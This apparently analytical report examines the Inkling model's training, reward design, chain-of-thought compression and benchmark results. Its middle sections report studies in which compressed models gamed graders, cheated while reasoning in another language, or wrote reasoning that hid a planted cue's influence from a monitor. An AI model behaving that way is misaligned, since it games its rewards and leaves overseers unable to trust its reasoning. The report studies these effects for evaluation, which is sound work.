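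The main evidence for this stage is a chart of the model's score on a group of reasoning tests that the company kept out of training. Mishra (2026) reports in *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* that the score rose from 0.264 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.356 for the released model, a gain of about 35%. The company's text gives neither number. Mishra probably took them from the company's chart, which the guide reproduces beside them, so they are plausible but unconfirmed.

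Thinking Machines Lab describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of rollouts grows by the same factor:

score = a + b · log₁₀(rollouts)

Suppose, for illustration, that the whole gain of 0.092 came between 30,000 and 30 million rollouts, so that each of the three tenfold increases added about 0.031. Gaining another 0.031 would take a total of 300 million rollouts. A log-linear curve has not hit a ceiling, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many additional rollouts as the last.

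The scores are hard to interpret. The company says the group includes AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, on which the released Inkling scored 97.1%, 87.2% and 29.7%. Those scores average 71%, twice the final score on the chart. The group may contain harder tests, or the company may have used a lower effort setting. The caption also calls the measure a "reward", so it may include a deduction for long answers. Without the formula, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from more correct answers.

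The claim is more believable because Microsoft AI's technical report for *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning. That model has 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident if it rewards only correct answers, because a confident wrong guess then scores no lower than admitting uncertainty. Thinking Machines Lab used several kinds of reward to counter this. For forecasts, it trained Inkling on real-world questions whose outcomes were already known and scored its probabilities with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability.

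The company did not name the rules it used. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a large set of similar questions, 70% of which turn out "yes":

| Forecast | Penalty if yes | Penalty if no | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
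| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is lowest for a forecast of 70%. More generally, if the true probability is q, the average penalty for a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Without the squares, a forecast of 70% would get an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so training would push the model to exaggerate.

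If a model is trained on past questions and its pretraining data included an article about the outcome, it can remember the answer and earn a high reward without forecasting. It would then learn to be overconfident about events that haven't happened yet. Developers can avoid this by using only questions that resolved after the pretraining data ends. Thinking Machines may have done so, but it did not describe its safeguards.

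### Two graders for longer answers

Longer answers rarely have a single outcome to score, so the company combined two automated graders for them. The rubric grader compares the answer with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The claims grader searches the web to check each factual claim and deducts points for those that fail the check.

The company warned that with the rubric grader alone, a model can raise its score by listing every fact that might be on the checklist. The claims grader has the opposite weakness, though the company did not spell this out. A model can avoid almost all errors by saying almost nothing.

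| Answer | Items covered | False claims | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everything plausible | 5 of 5 | 7 | 0.3 |
| One safe fact | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Used alone, the rubric grader would score the answer with seven errors highest, and the claims grader would score the careful answer and the nearly empty one the same. Their combined score favors the careful answer only if the penalty for false claims is large enough. At 0.02 per false claim, the answer with seven errors would still score highest, at 0.86. Thinking Machines did not publish the weights it used to combine the scores or how often the graders make mistakes. A web search can also support a common error or miss a true but obscure fact.

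The company says the combination made answers more helpful while reducing hallucination (false statements presented as fact). The design makes this plausible, but the company did not publish a before-and-after comparison, which would be much better evidence.

### When "I don't know" pays

Neither grader directly rewards a model for showing how sure it is, so Thinking Machines Lab added other training data. The largest set was short factual questions that the model could decline to answer. The company set the rewards so that answering would earn more on average than declining only if the model was likely to be right.

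Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model breaks even by answering at 50% confidence. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, it should answer only above 75% confidence. Answering would then lose 0.6 points on average at 60% confidence and gain 0.6 at 90%. Many ordinary benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is always the better choice. The company did not publish its own values, so Inkling's intended break-even point is unknown.

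How confident the model should be before it answers also depends on the user. A doctor may want no answer unless the model is at least 95% confident, while someone brainstorming may want every guess. Thinking Machines therefore included training prompts that encouraged hedging and others that forbade it, to teach the model to follow such instructions. Customers can test this by asking the same questions with and without permission to guess.

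The lesson is less certain to carry over to long answers. The company introduced these datasets to improve how the model expresses uncertainty in long answers, but the largest one contains short questions. Deciding which of a report's forty claims to hedge is a different skill from declining to answer one question.

Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that governments may censor, but it did not explain how. Censorship is a natural concern for a model that learned from Kimi.

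### How much the company disclosed

Thinking Machines Lab covered training in three short paragraphs of the model card. It left out the 45 trillion tokens, the optimisers and Kimi K2.5, all of which it disclosed in its announcement the same day. Simon Willison rightly complained the day after the release that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs, and that the page on training data it links to had "almost nothing of interest".

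Thinking Machines Lab wrote that its page on data, *Training Data Documentation*, "reflects general practices, not specific to any single model". The company gave the amount of data as "trillions of tokens". The page's headings closely follow the items that a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose.

The EU summary, which Willison did not discuss, is more informative. The company ticked the highest size band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, a million hours of audio and a million hours of video. It said it had licensed some text and images from rights holders, bought other private datasets, and run its own web crawlers in 2025 and 2026. It answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from its other services. That answer should matter to Tinker customers, whose private data the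 company handles.

Several other answers on the legally required form are too vague to be useful. The company named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models use. It wrote "N/A" where the form asks for the names of its crawlers, so website owners can't search their logs for those names. The form also asks for the most relevant domain names, but the company only described types of content. It named none of the models behind its synthetic data, although the form asks for them and the company had mentioned Kimi K2.5 in the announcement.

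The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, scored the summary on July 20, 2026. It gave 67% for transparency and 71% for usefulness, a C+ on both, and said the company lost points mainly for giving general information where the form encourages detail. The section on crawled data scored lowest, with 57% for transparency and 40% for usefulness, while the section on user data got full marks for transparency. These scores seem fair, but they measure how well the company filled in the form. The lab would need access to the data to check whether the answers were true.

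A perfect score would still leave much unexplained. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the Californian and European rules leave the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems hidden. For example, the company disclosed that it filtered Inkling's data for quality and safety, but a reader can't tell what it removed or why.

Thinking Machines disclosed enough for a specialist to understand the general approach, and its account of the truthfulness training is unusually clear for a product announcement. It did not disclose enough for anyone to audit the work. The main gaps are:

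- **Data mix.** The company has not published the shares of text, images, audio and video, the shares of different languages, or how often it repeated data.
- **Knowledge cutoff.** The model card mentions a training cutoff without a date. In the EU summary, the company put its latest data collection in July 2026, the month of the release, but this could refer to data for the last stages of post-training.
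- **Resources.** The number of chips, the training time, the energy use and the cost are all unpublished.
- **Borrowed answers.** Nobody outside knows how many examples came from Kimi K2.5, which other models contributed, or how the company filtered their answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The company published neither its tasks nor the weights of its rewards, and it gave no results for the model with parts of this training removed.
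- **Overlap with benchmarks.** The company scored some Terminal Bench answers as zero because the model had found the solutions through web search. It did not report whether questions from its other benchmarks were in the training data, which would make those scores look better than they should.

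## How the model's written reasoning became shorter during training

Inkling writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Thinking Machines Lab reported that this reasoning became more concise during reinforcement learning and dropped "grammatical overhead", which in practice means small words such as "the" and "to". According to the company, the reasoning stayed comprehensible and the change did not affect the final response.

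The company did not explain what it meant by "unaffected". Inkling's scores on reasoning tests rose during the same training, so its answers must have changed. The company probably meant that the final answers stayed in ordinary prose while the reasoning became clipped.

Shorter reasoning makes Inkling faster and cheaper to run. But people read a chain of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, and developers run automated monitors over it to catch cheating. If training removes the real reasons along with words like "a" and "the", the chain of thought becomes less useful for both purposes.

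### The before-and-after example

Thinking Machines illustrated the change with two excerpts of Inkling's reasoning about the same maths problem, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late. The problem comes from theoretical physics and concerns small disturbances in a curved five-dimensional space. Both excerpts appear in a pre-publication copy of the announcement that another website reposted.

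The early excerpt begins "We need to understand the operator." The late one begins "We need determine eigenvalue problem" and contains no articles ("a," "an" or "the"), while the early one has nine. The early excerpt is also longer, with 86 words and symbols to the late one's 69 when the text is split at spaces, but that difference means little because the company chose where to cut the excerpts.

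The late excerpt also covers more of the problem. In the early one, the model spends most of its words on a single term of the geometry and confirms the same conclusion twice. In the late one, it raises the same doubt, resolves it and moves on to the form of the solution. It still writes "Wait" and "Actually" when it checks itself, so training did not remove self-correction, at least in this excerpt.

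A physicist could follow both excerpts, but the late one takes more effort because one formula breaks off halfway with a question mark and the model doesn't spell out the specialist abbreviation "TT". According to the copy's caption, the late reasoning reached the same answer, but neither excerpt includes the answer.

The released model doesn't always use the clipped style. Documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts web services, includes a sample reply in which Inkling reasons about a request for the weather in Paris in two complete sentences, with articles. That request is very easy, though, and perhaps the style appears mainly in long technical reasoning.

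### How the effort setting works

The likely cause of the change is the method that Thinking Machines used to make Inkling's thinking effort adjustable. For each training task, the company put an effort level in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. It also changed how much each token cost the model. The company did not publish the formula, but the simplest version is

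reward = correctness − c × tokens

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the price of a token. A low effort level goes with a high price and a high effort level with a low one.

Suppose the model can reason about a problem in three ways. It can write full sentences, it can write the same steps in clipped language, or it can also leave some steps out and be wrong more often. The numbers here are invented:

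| Reasoning | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Average reward at c = 0.0001 | Average reward at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 1,000 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Same steps, clipped | 700 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Clipped, with steps left out | 300 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The clipped version scores higher than full sentences whenever the penalty per token, c, is above zero, because it is right just as often and uses 300 fewer tokens. Leaving out steps saves another 400 tokens but lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.2, so it raises the score only if c is above 0.2 / 400, or 0.0005. In this example, training at high effort would therefore favour clipped but complete reasoning, while training at low effort would favour skipping steps.

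The same arithmetic explains how the model learns when to stop reasoning. If another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points, they are worth writing only if c is below 0.00005. Over many tasks, the model comes to associate each effort level with the amount of reasoning that was worthwhile at that level. After training, the model is no longer penalized for tokens, and the system message alone prompts it to use the amount of reasoning it learned.

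In Hugging Face's library, users choose among seven effort levels, from "none" to "max". Thinking Machines Lab's own charts use numbers from 0.2 to 0.99, and most of its published scores were measured at 0.99. Other developers have since also trained several effort levels together. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition says the main addition to its earlier method is an algorithm that trains all of a coding model's effort levels in one run.

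### Whether efficiency alone explains it

Thinking Machines wrote that the reward did not target the change in style and that "efficiency alone drove the compression". The company's description supports the first claim, since it mentions no reward for dropping articles. But a penalty on every token directly rewards shorter text, and leaving out "the" is one of the safest ways to shorten a sentence, so the company could have predicted this style.

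Showing that the token penalty alone caused the change is harder. A direct test would be to train the same model again with the penalty set to zero and check whether it keeps articles such as "a" and "the" in its reasoning. The company has not reported such a run, which would be expensive at Inkling's scale.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's language by accident. When an attempt succeeds, training usually makes everything in it more likely, including words that did nothing to help. *towards a typology of strange llm chains of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing red socks after winning a few games in them. The post contrasts such accidents with a new "language" that a model develops because it makes the reasoning more effective. Accident is a better explanation for stray nonsense words than for missing articles, since leaving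 out articles saves tokens and is therefore useful when training penalizes token use.

Inkling might also have picked up the style from Kimi K2.5, which generated some of the example answers used at the start of post-training. The published example is evidence against this, because its early excerpt was produced after that stage and is still wordy and grammatical.

The company's explanation is therefore the most likely one, though unproven. The company could strengthen its case with data it presumably has. If the penalty on tokens caused the clipped style, reasoning at low effort should have dropped articles such as "the" sooner than reasoning at high effort. The difference might be small, since all effort levels share the same weights and a style learned at one level could spread to the others.

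### Shorter, clipped or incomplete

Some press coverage said that Inkling had learned to curtail its own reasoning. That description runs together changes with very different consequences. Take a train that covers 60 kilometres an hour on a 240-kilometre trip, and a question about how far it still has to go after three hours:

- **Full sentences:** "The train travels 60 kilometres in each hour, so it has travelled 180 kilometres. The trip is 240 kilometres, so 60 kilometres remain."
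- **Clipped grammar:** "60 per hour, 3 hours, 180 done. 240 − 180 = 60 left."
- **Missing steps:** "60 kilometres left."

A reader can check the clipped version as easily as the full one, but can't check the last version at all. A token count would show only that the clipped and last versions are both shorter than the full one. A model can also use fewer tokens while still writing grammatical sentences, by checking its result once instead of three times.

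Thinking Machines reported that Inkling's written reasoning became more concise and its grammar more clipped during training. It did not report that the reasoning leaves out steps, but it published nothing that would rule this out. Correct answers would not show that every step was written down, because a model can do a step internally without writing it.

Other studies make it plausible that Inkling lost little accuracy by writing less. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, cut average response length by 20–40% with comparable or higher accuracy. Their method is gentler than a flat length penalty because it penalises a long attempt only on problems that the model has already mastered and for which it has produced a shorter solution.

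Clipped grammar doesn't seem to have any advantage beyond saving tokens. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* compared instructions such as "be concise", "use bullet points" and "remove grammar", and found the same tradeoff between length and accuracy for all of them. Each problem also seemed to require a minimum number of tokens. However, these models were only prompted to write less, and training can teach a model to do more with the same number of tokens.

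### The same effect at Cognition

Thinking Machines pointed to a similar observation at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), published one week before Inkling's release, listed "concise reasoning" among the tendencies Cognition's coding model had acquired in training. The researchers had used what they call an alternating length penalty to encourage concise output without sacrificing correctness. The penalty was part of their method for long tasks, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

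Cognition saw the same change in its own model, which makes it less likely that Inkling's was a fluke. This does not show that the length penalty caused the change, because both companies combined a length penalty with reinforcement learning. If a model became just as terse without a length penalty, that would be strong evidence against Thinking Machines' explanation. Both models are also linked to Moonshot, and Cognition started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

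### Whether brevity makes reasoning less faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its answer. Faithfulness is separate from readability, because a model can write a clear argument that had little to do with its decision, or a cryptic one that gives the real reasons.

The most detailed recent test comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three kinds of pressure to write less:

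- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, so it puts no pressure on attempts that are already short.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested it with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- GLP, short for group length penalty, rewards correct attempts for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

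L1 is the closest to Inkling's training, since it also combines an instruction about length with a matching reward. However, Thinking Machines penalized length instead of setting a target for it, as L1 does.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers showed other models a question and the trained model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. They did this with and without the chain of thought. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning delivers:

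faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, they gain 10 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 33%. The original models scored between 29.8% and 38.4%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its faithfulness score from 38.4% to around 21%. But shorter reasoning is not necessarily less faithful. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, and ThinkPrune shortened the same model's reasoning by 42% without lowering its score.

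The losses in faithfulness came mainly from models that no longer answered consistently. Across the 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. On one task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for 1% of the others. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its faithfulness score on the task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

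A reader could therefore fully understand Inkling's reasoning, which the company says stayed comprehensible, and still learn little about what the model will do next.

### Whether a monitor can still catch a bad influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, which is whether someone who reads only the reasoning can tell that something improper influenced the answer. They planted cues in the input, such as a user's political views or a sentence claiming that most doctors would choose a particular wrong diagnosis. A separate model then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had changed the answer. The score is high only if that model detects real influence and avoids false alarms.

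Shorter reasoning still revealed when a model was adapting its advice to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained using L1 with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.87 to 0.62.

The most compressed models' reasoning obscured the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue and gave clinical reasons for the same wrong answer. The monitor classified 40% of these responses as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on its own. Both patterns would mislead a monitor even if every sentence were easy to read.

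The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on how short the reasoning was. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

The same paper summarises earlier results, which are mixed. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, another LessWrong post, reports that a length penalty made Qwen3-4B lazier and more prone to shortcuts but had no "critically bad side-effects".

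*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied a larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and found that compressing its reasoning made it harder to monitor. Further training to make the reasoning more informative recovered 42.4% of the lost monitorability on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and kept 82.2% of the token savings. If compression had halved the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500, for example, the retrained model would use about 590. The result suggests that developers can recover some monitorability with few extra tokens, although more than half of the loss remained.

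The research gives some reason to test whether Inkling's written reasoning has become misleading, but no reason to assume that it has. The risk grows when reasoning is heavily compressed, and Thinking Machines has not disclosed how much it compressed Inkling's. The experiments were also much smaller than Inkling's training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjusted small add-on weights in small models and did not test agents that use tools, while Thinking Machines ran more than 30 million rollouts on a model over a hundred times larger.

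### What outsiders can check

The company's evidence is a short description and one example that it selected. It did not publish the average length of the reasoning at different points in training or how often the clipped style appears, nor did it report testing whether readers could follow the reasoning or find mistakes in it. None of the evaluations in its model card measures readability or faithfulness. John Schulman, the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper on faithfulness, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

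Anyone who can run Inkling can help answer some of these questions. Researchers could plant errors in its reasoning and see whether readers find them, or repeat the tests with planted cues on the released model. They could also ask the same questions at every effort level and count how often the model writes "a" and "the", to see whether its style becomes more clipped as effort falls. Customers who plan to monitor Inkling's chain of thought have reason to run these tests at the effort level they intend to use, since a monitor that works at effort 0.99 may miss more at 0.2.

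Outsiders who have only the finished model can't measure how much training shortened its reasoning. In experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the amount of shortening was the best predictor of lost monitorability. Comparing Inkling's reasoning with another model's would not help, because the length of reasoning differs between models from the start.

Outsiders also cannot establish the cause from the finished model. They could train it further without a penalty on tokens, but nothing in that reward would encourage the model to restore the articles, so their continued absence would prove little. As with the short convolutions, a fair test would require training two copies of a small model, one with a token penalty and one without. If only the penalized copy's reasoning became clipped, the company's explanation would be much stronger.

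## The company's own benchmark results

At launch, Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's scores on 24 benchmarks, alongside scores for five open-weight and three closed models. Anyone with the weights can rerun the tests, so Inkling's scores are better evidence than the company's account of its training. They are less reliable for ranking Inkling against the other models, because different organisations tested different models, sometimes with different software.

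The table gives eight of the results Thinking Machines Lab published, all in percent.

| Test | What the model must do | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Answer very hard academic questions | 29.7 | 26.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 35.9 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 77.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 95.0 | 82.2 |
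| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs on a command line | 63.8 | 56.4 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 64 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| MCP Atlas | Combine several software tools | 74.1 | 44.7 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| τ³-Banking | Serve a bank's customers using its documents | 23.7 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall short facts | 43.9 | 32.4 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
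| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the form of an answer | 79.8 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| MMMU Pro | Answer college-level questions about images | 73.5 | – | 79.0 | – | – | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Inkling outscored Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter open-weight model, on 13 of the 14 tests for which the company gave scores for both models, excluding three tests of refusing harmful requests. It trailed GLM 5.2 on 12 of 14 tests, including every reasoning and coding test. It did better against Kimi K2.6, leading on 7 of 18 tests, mostly in tool use, factual recall and following instructions.

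IFBench is the only capability test on which Inkling beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers 58 kinds of rule that a program can check, and Fable 5, which leads on most of the other tests, came last. The result matters to customers who need output in a strict format, but it doesn't show that Inkling understands complicated requests better than Fable 5 does.

### Sound and images

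None of the other open-weight models in the launch table has an audio score. Hugging Face called Inkling the first open model with about a trillion parameters and a million-token context to accept text, images and sound. Smaller open models accept sound, so Thinking Machines also compared Inkling with some of those. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the figures for MiMo V2.5, a 310-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

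| Model | Weights | Audio MC | MMAU | VoiceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 56.6% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open | 24.3% | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Open | 23.2% | 76.7% | 89.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 | Open | 30.4% | 73.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus | Closed | 37.6% | 81.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 66.8% | 82.5% | 94.3% |

Inkling scored far above every other model except Gemini on Audio MC, which tests spoken conversations with several turns. Thinking Machines ran that test on the other models itself because they were not on the official leaderboard, so an outside repeat would be valuable. On MMAU, which has questions about speech, music and other sounds, Inkling only tied with Qwen3-Omni, a much smaller model. VoiceBench grades answers by matching text, so the company added an instruction about answer format to keep formatting from affecting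 the scores. Formatting could still explain a lead of two or three points on that test.

Inkling trailed Kimi K2.6 on all three vision tests, including CharXiv, which has questions about scientific charts. Letting Inkling crop and enlarge the charts with Python raised its CharXiv score from 78.1% to 82.0%, but the same tool raised Kimi's from 80.4% to 86.7%.

The company's table has no test of reading text in images or of reading long documents. NVIDIA later tested Inkling-Small on both for its technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Inkling-Small scored 54.2% on the English part of OCRBench v2 and 49.1% on MMLongBench-Doc, the lowest of the five models on each test. The larger Inkling may do better, but a customer who wants to process scanned paperwork should test it first.

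### Effort curves

The company ran three benchmarks at several levels of thinking effort, on a scale from 0 to just under 1, and plotted each score against the average number of tokens the model wrote. The curves show customers how much accuracy they lose by paying for less reasoning. The default in Tinker's software is 0.9, according to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, so customers who keep the default may get somewhat lower scores than the published ones.

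The claim about Nemotron comes from the Terminal-Bench curve. Thinking Machines Lab found the point where Inkling's score equalled Nemotron 3 Ultra's and reported that Inkling had used a third as many tokens to get there. Inkling also does less arithmetic per token, with 41 billion active parameters to Nemotron's 55 billion. Multiplying the two ratios gives

1/3 × 41/55 ≈ 0.25

so Inkling would need about a quarter of the computation to write its output. This leaves out the work of reading files and tool results, which can be most of the work in a long coding task.

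The comparison also favours Inkling in one respect, because the company could pick any point on Inkling's curve but plotted Nemotron only at its default setting. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with a medium-effort mode. In the later Nemotron 3.5 Super, the medium-effort mode used 2.2 times fewer tokens and lost about 9% of accuracy. If Ultra's mode works similarly, a fair comparison would probably narrow Inkling's advantage but not remove it.

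Inkling doesn't save tokens on every test. In figures that Thinking Machines Lab published two weeks later, Inkling and Nemotron generated about the same number of tokens per task on GDPval-AA, a test of office work (28,600 and 27,200). Inkling scored higher, 1238 to 1164. On AA-Briefcase, which has longer office projects, Inkling generated 52,200 tokens to Nemotron's 47,500 and scored slightly lower.

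Inkling's token efficiency is clearer in comparison with the large Chinese models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) that Inkling averaged 25,000 output tokens per task across the tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 38,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 43,000 for GLM 5.2. GLM also scored higher than Inkling on most tests, so some of its extra tokens presumably improved its answers.

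### Forecasting and admitting ignorance

Thinking Machines trained Inkling to give honest probabilities and tested it on two forecasting benchmarks. ForecastBench uses the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score where higher is better, while Prophet Arena uses the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better.

| Model | ForecastBench, no search | ForecastBench, with search | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
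| Inkling | 61.1 ± 0.79 | 63.7 ± 0.82 | 0.1617 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.1 ± 0.41 | 64.7 ± 1.28 | 0.1598 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.6 ± 0.99 | 58.6 ± 0.66 | 0.1605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 ± 0.56 | 64.3 ± 1.05 | 0.1594 |
| Grok 4.3 | 61.7 ± 0.54 | 63.2 ± 0.82 | 0.1715 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.1 ± 0.54 | – | 0.1675 |

With search, Inkling's score is indistinguishable from those of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok, since the gaps are about the size of the reported margins or smaller. Only its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is clear. Without search, Inkling also leads GPT-5.5 by 2.0 points. The company did not say what its margins represent, but if they are standard errors, the standard error of that gap is √(0.79² + 0.41²), or 0.89. The lead is a little over twice that, which is decent evidence of a real difference.

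These are very good results for an open-weight model. However, the company ran these tests between June 30 and July 13 on a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the one it released. Further training can change how confident a model is, so the released Inkling may forecast better or worse. The company also left Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models in its main table, out of this comparison.

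Inkling is less impressive at declining to answer factual questions when it doesn't know the answer. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it answered 40% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 63% of the rest, or about 38% of all questions, and declined or only partly answered the others. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives the score of about 2 in the company's table. Thinking Machines had trained the model to say "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong, but it still gave wrong answers more often than it declined to answer.

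### Who ran which test

Thinking Machines used scores from Artificial Analysis for both Inkling and its rivals on six tests. The tests are Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, AA-Omniscience and MMMU Pro. These are the fairest comparisons in the table because one firm tested all the models. Nemotron and GLM 5.2 have scores on five of the six. Inkling is ahead of Nemotron and behind GLM on all five, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the company's own testing.

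The coding scores are harder to compare. For SWE-Bench Verified, the company ran Inkling in a simple harness that gave it only a command line, and took the rivals' scores from their developers. For Terminal-Bench, it ran Inkling in its own coding harness and again used the developers' figures where it could. It gave zero for solutions found on the web, which can only have lowered Inkling's score, and other developers may not have applied the same rule. Raschka concluded that small differences between scores from such different set-ups are hard to interpret.

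Even some large gaps between models may come from the test set-up. In *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured Inkling at 55% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost nine points below the company's 63.8%. That difference is larger than the 7.4-point lead over Nemotron that the company reported.

NVIDIA's tests in October point the same way. It ran Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra under the same settings, which makes it possible to compare Inkling-Small's lead in the two companies' tests:

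| Test | Lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra, Thinking Machines | Lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 9.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.3 points | −1.4 points |
| IFBench | 0.8 points | −3.6 points |

Despite its interest in promoting Nemotron, NVIDIA also reported that Inkling-Small beat its new Nemotron 3.5 Super on SWE-Bench Verified, by 75.3% to 71.1%. It disclosed that results varied with the harness, too. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Inkling-Small scored 74.1% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Nobody has published the same comparison for the larger Inkling, so its coding lead over Nemotron is best treated as unsettled.

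### Which gaps are large enough to count

Chance also affects the scores, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions that someone could ask. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Inkling scored 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified and GLM scored 80.0%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the standard errors of these scores are 1.9 and 1.8 points, and the standard error of the 2.4-point gap is √(1.9² + 1.8²), or 2.6 points. A gap needs to be about twice its standard error to be good evidence of a real difference, and this one is smaller than its standard error.

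| Test | Questions | Inkling minus Nemotron | Inkling minus GLM 5.2 | Rough error on a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | +3.1 | −10.4 | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 500 | +6.9 | −2.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +0.5 | −2.3 | 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | about 90 | +7.4 | −18.9 | 7 |

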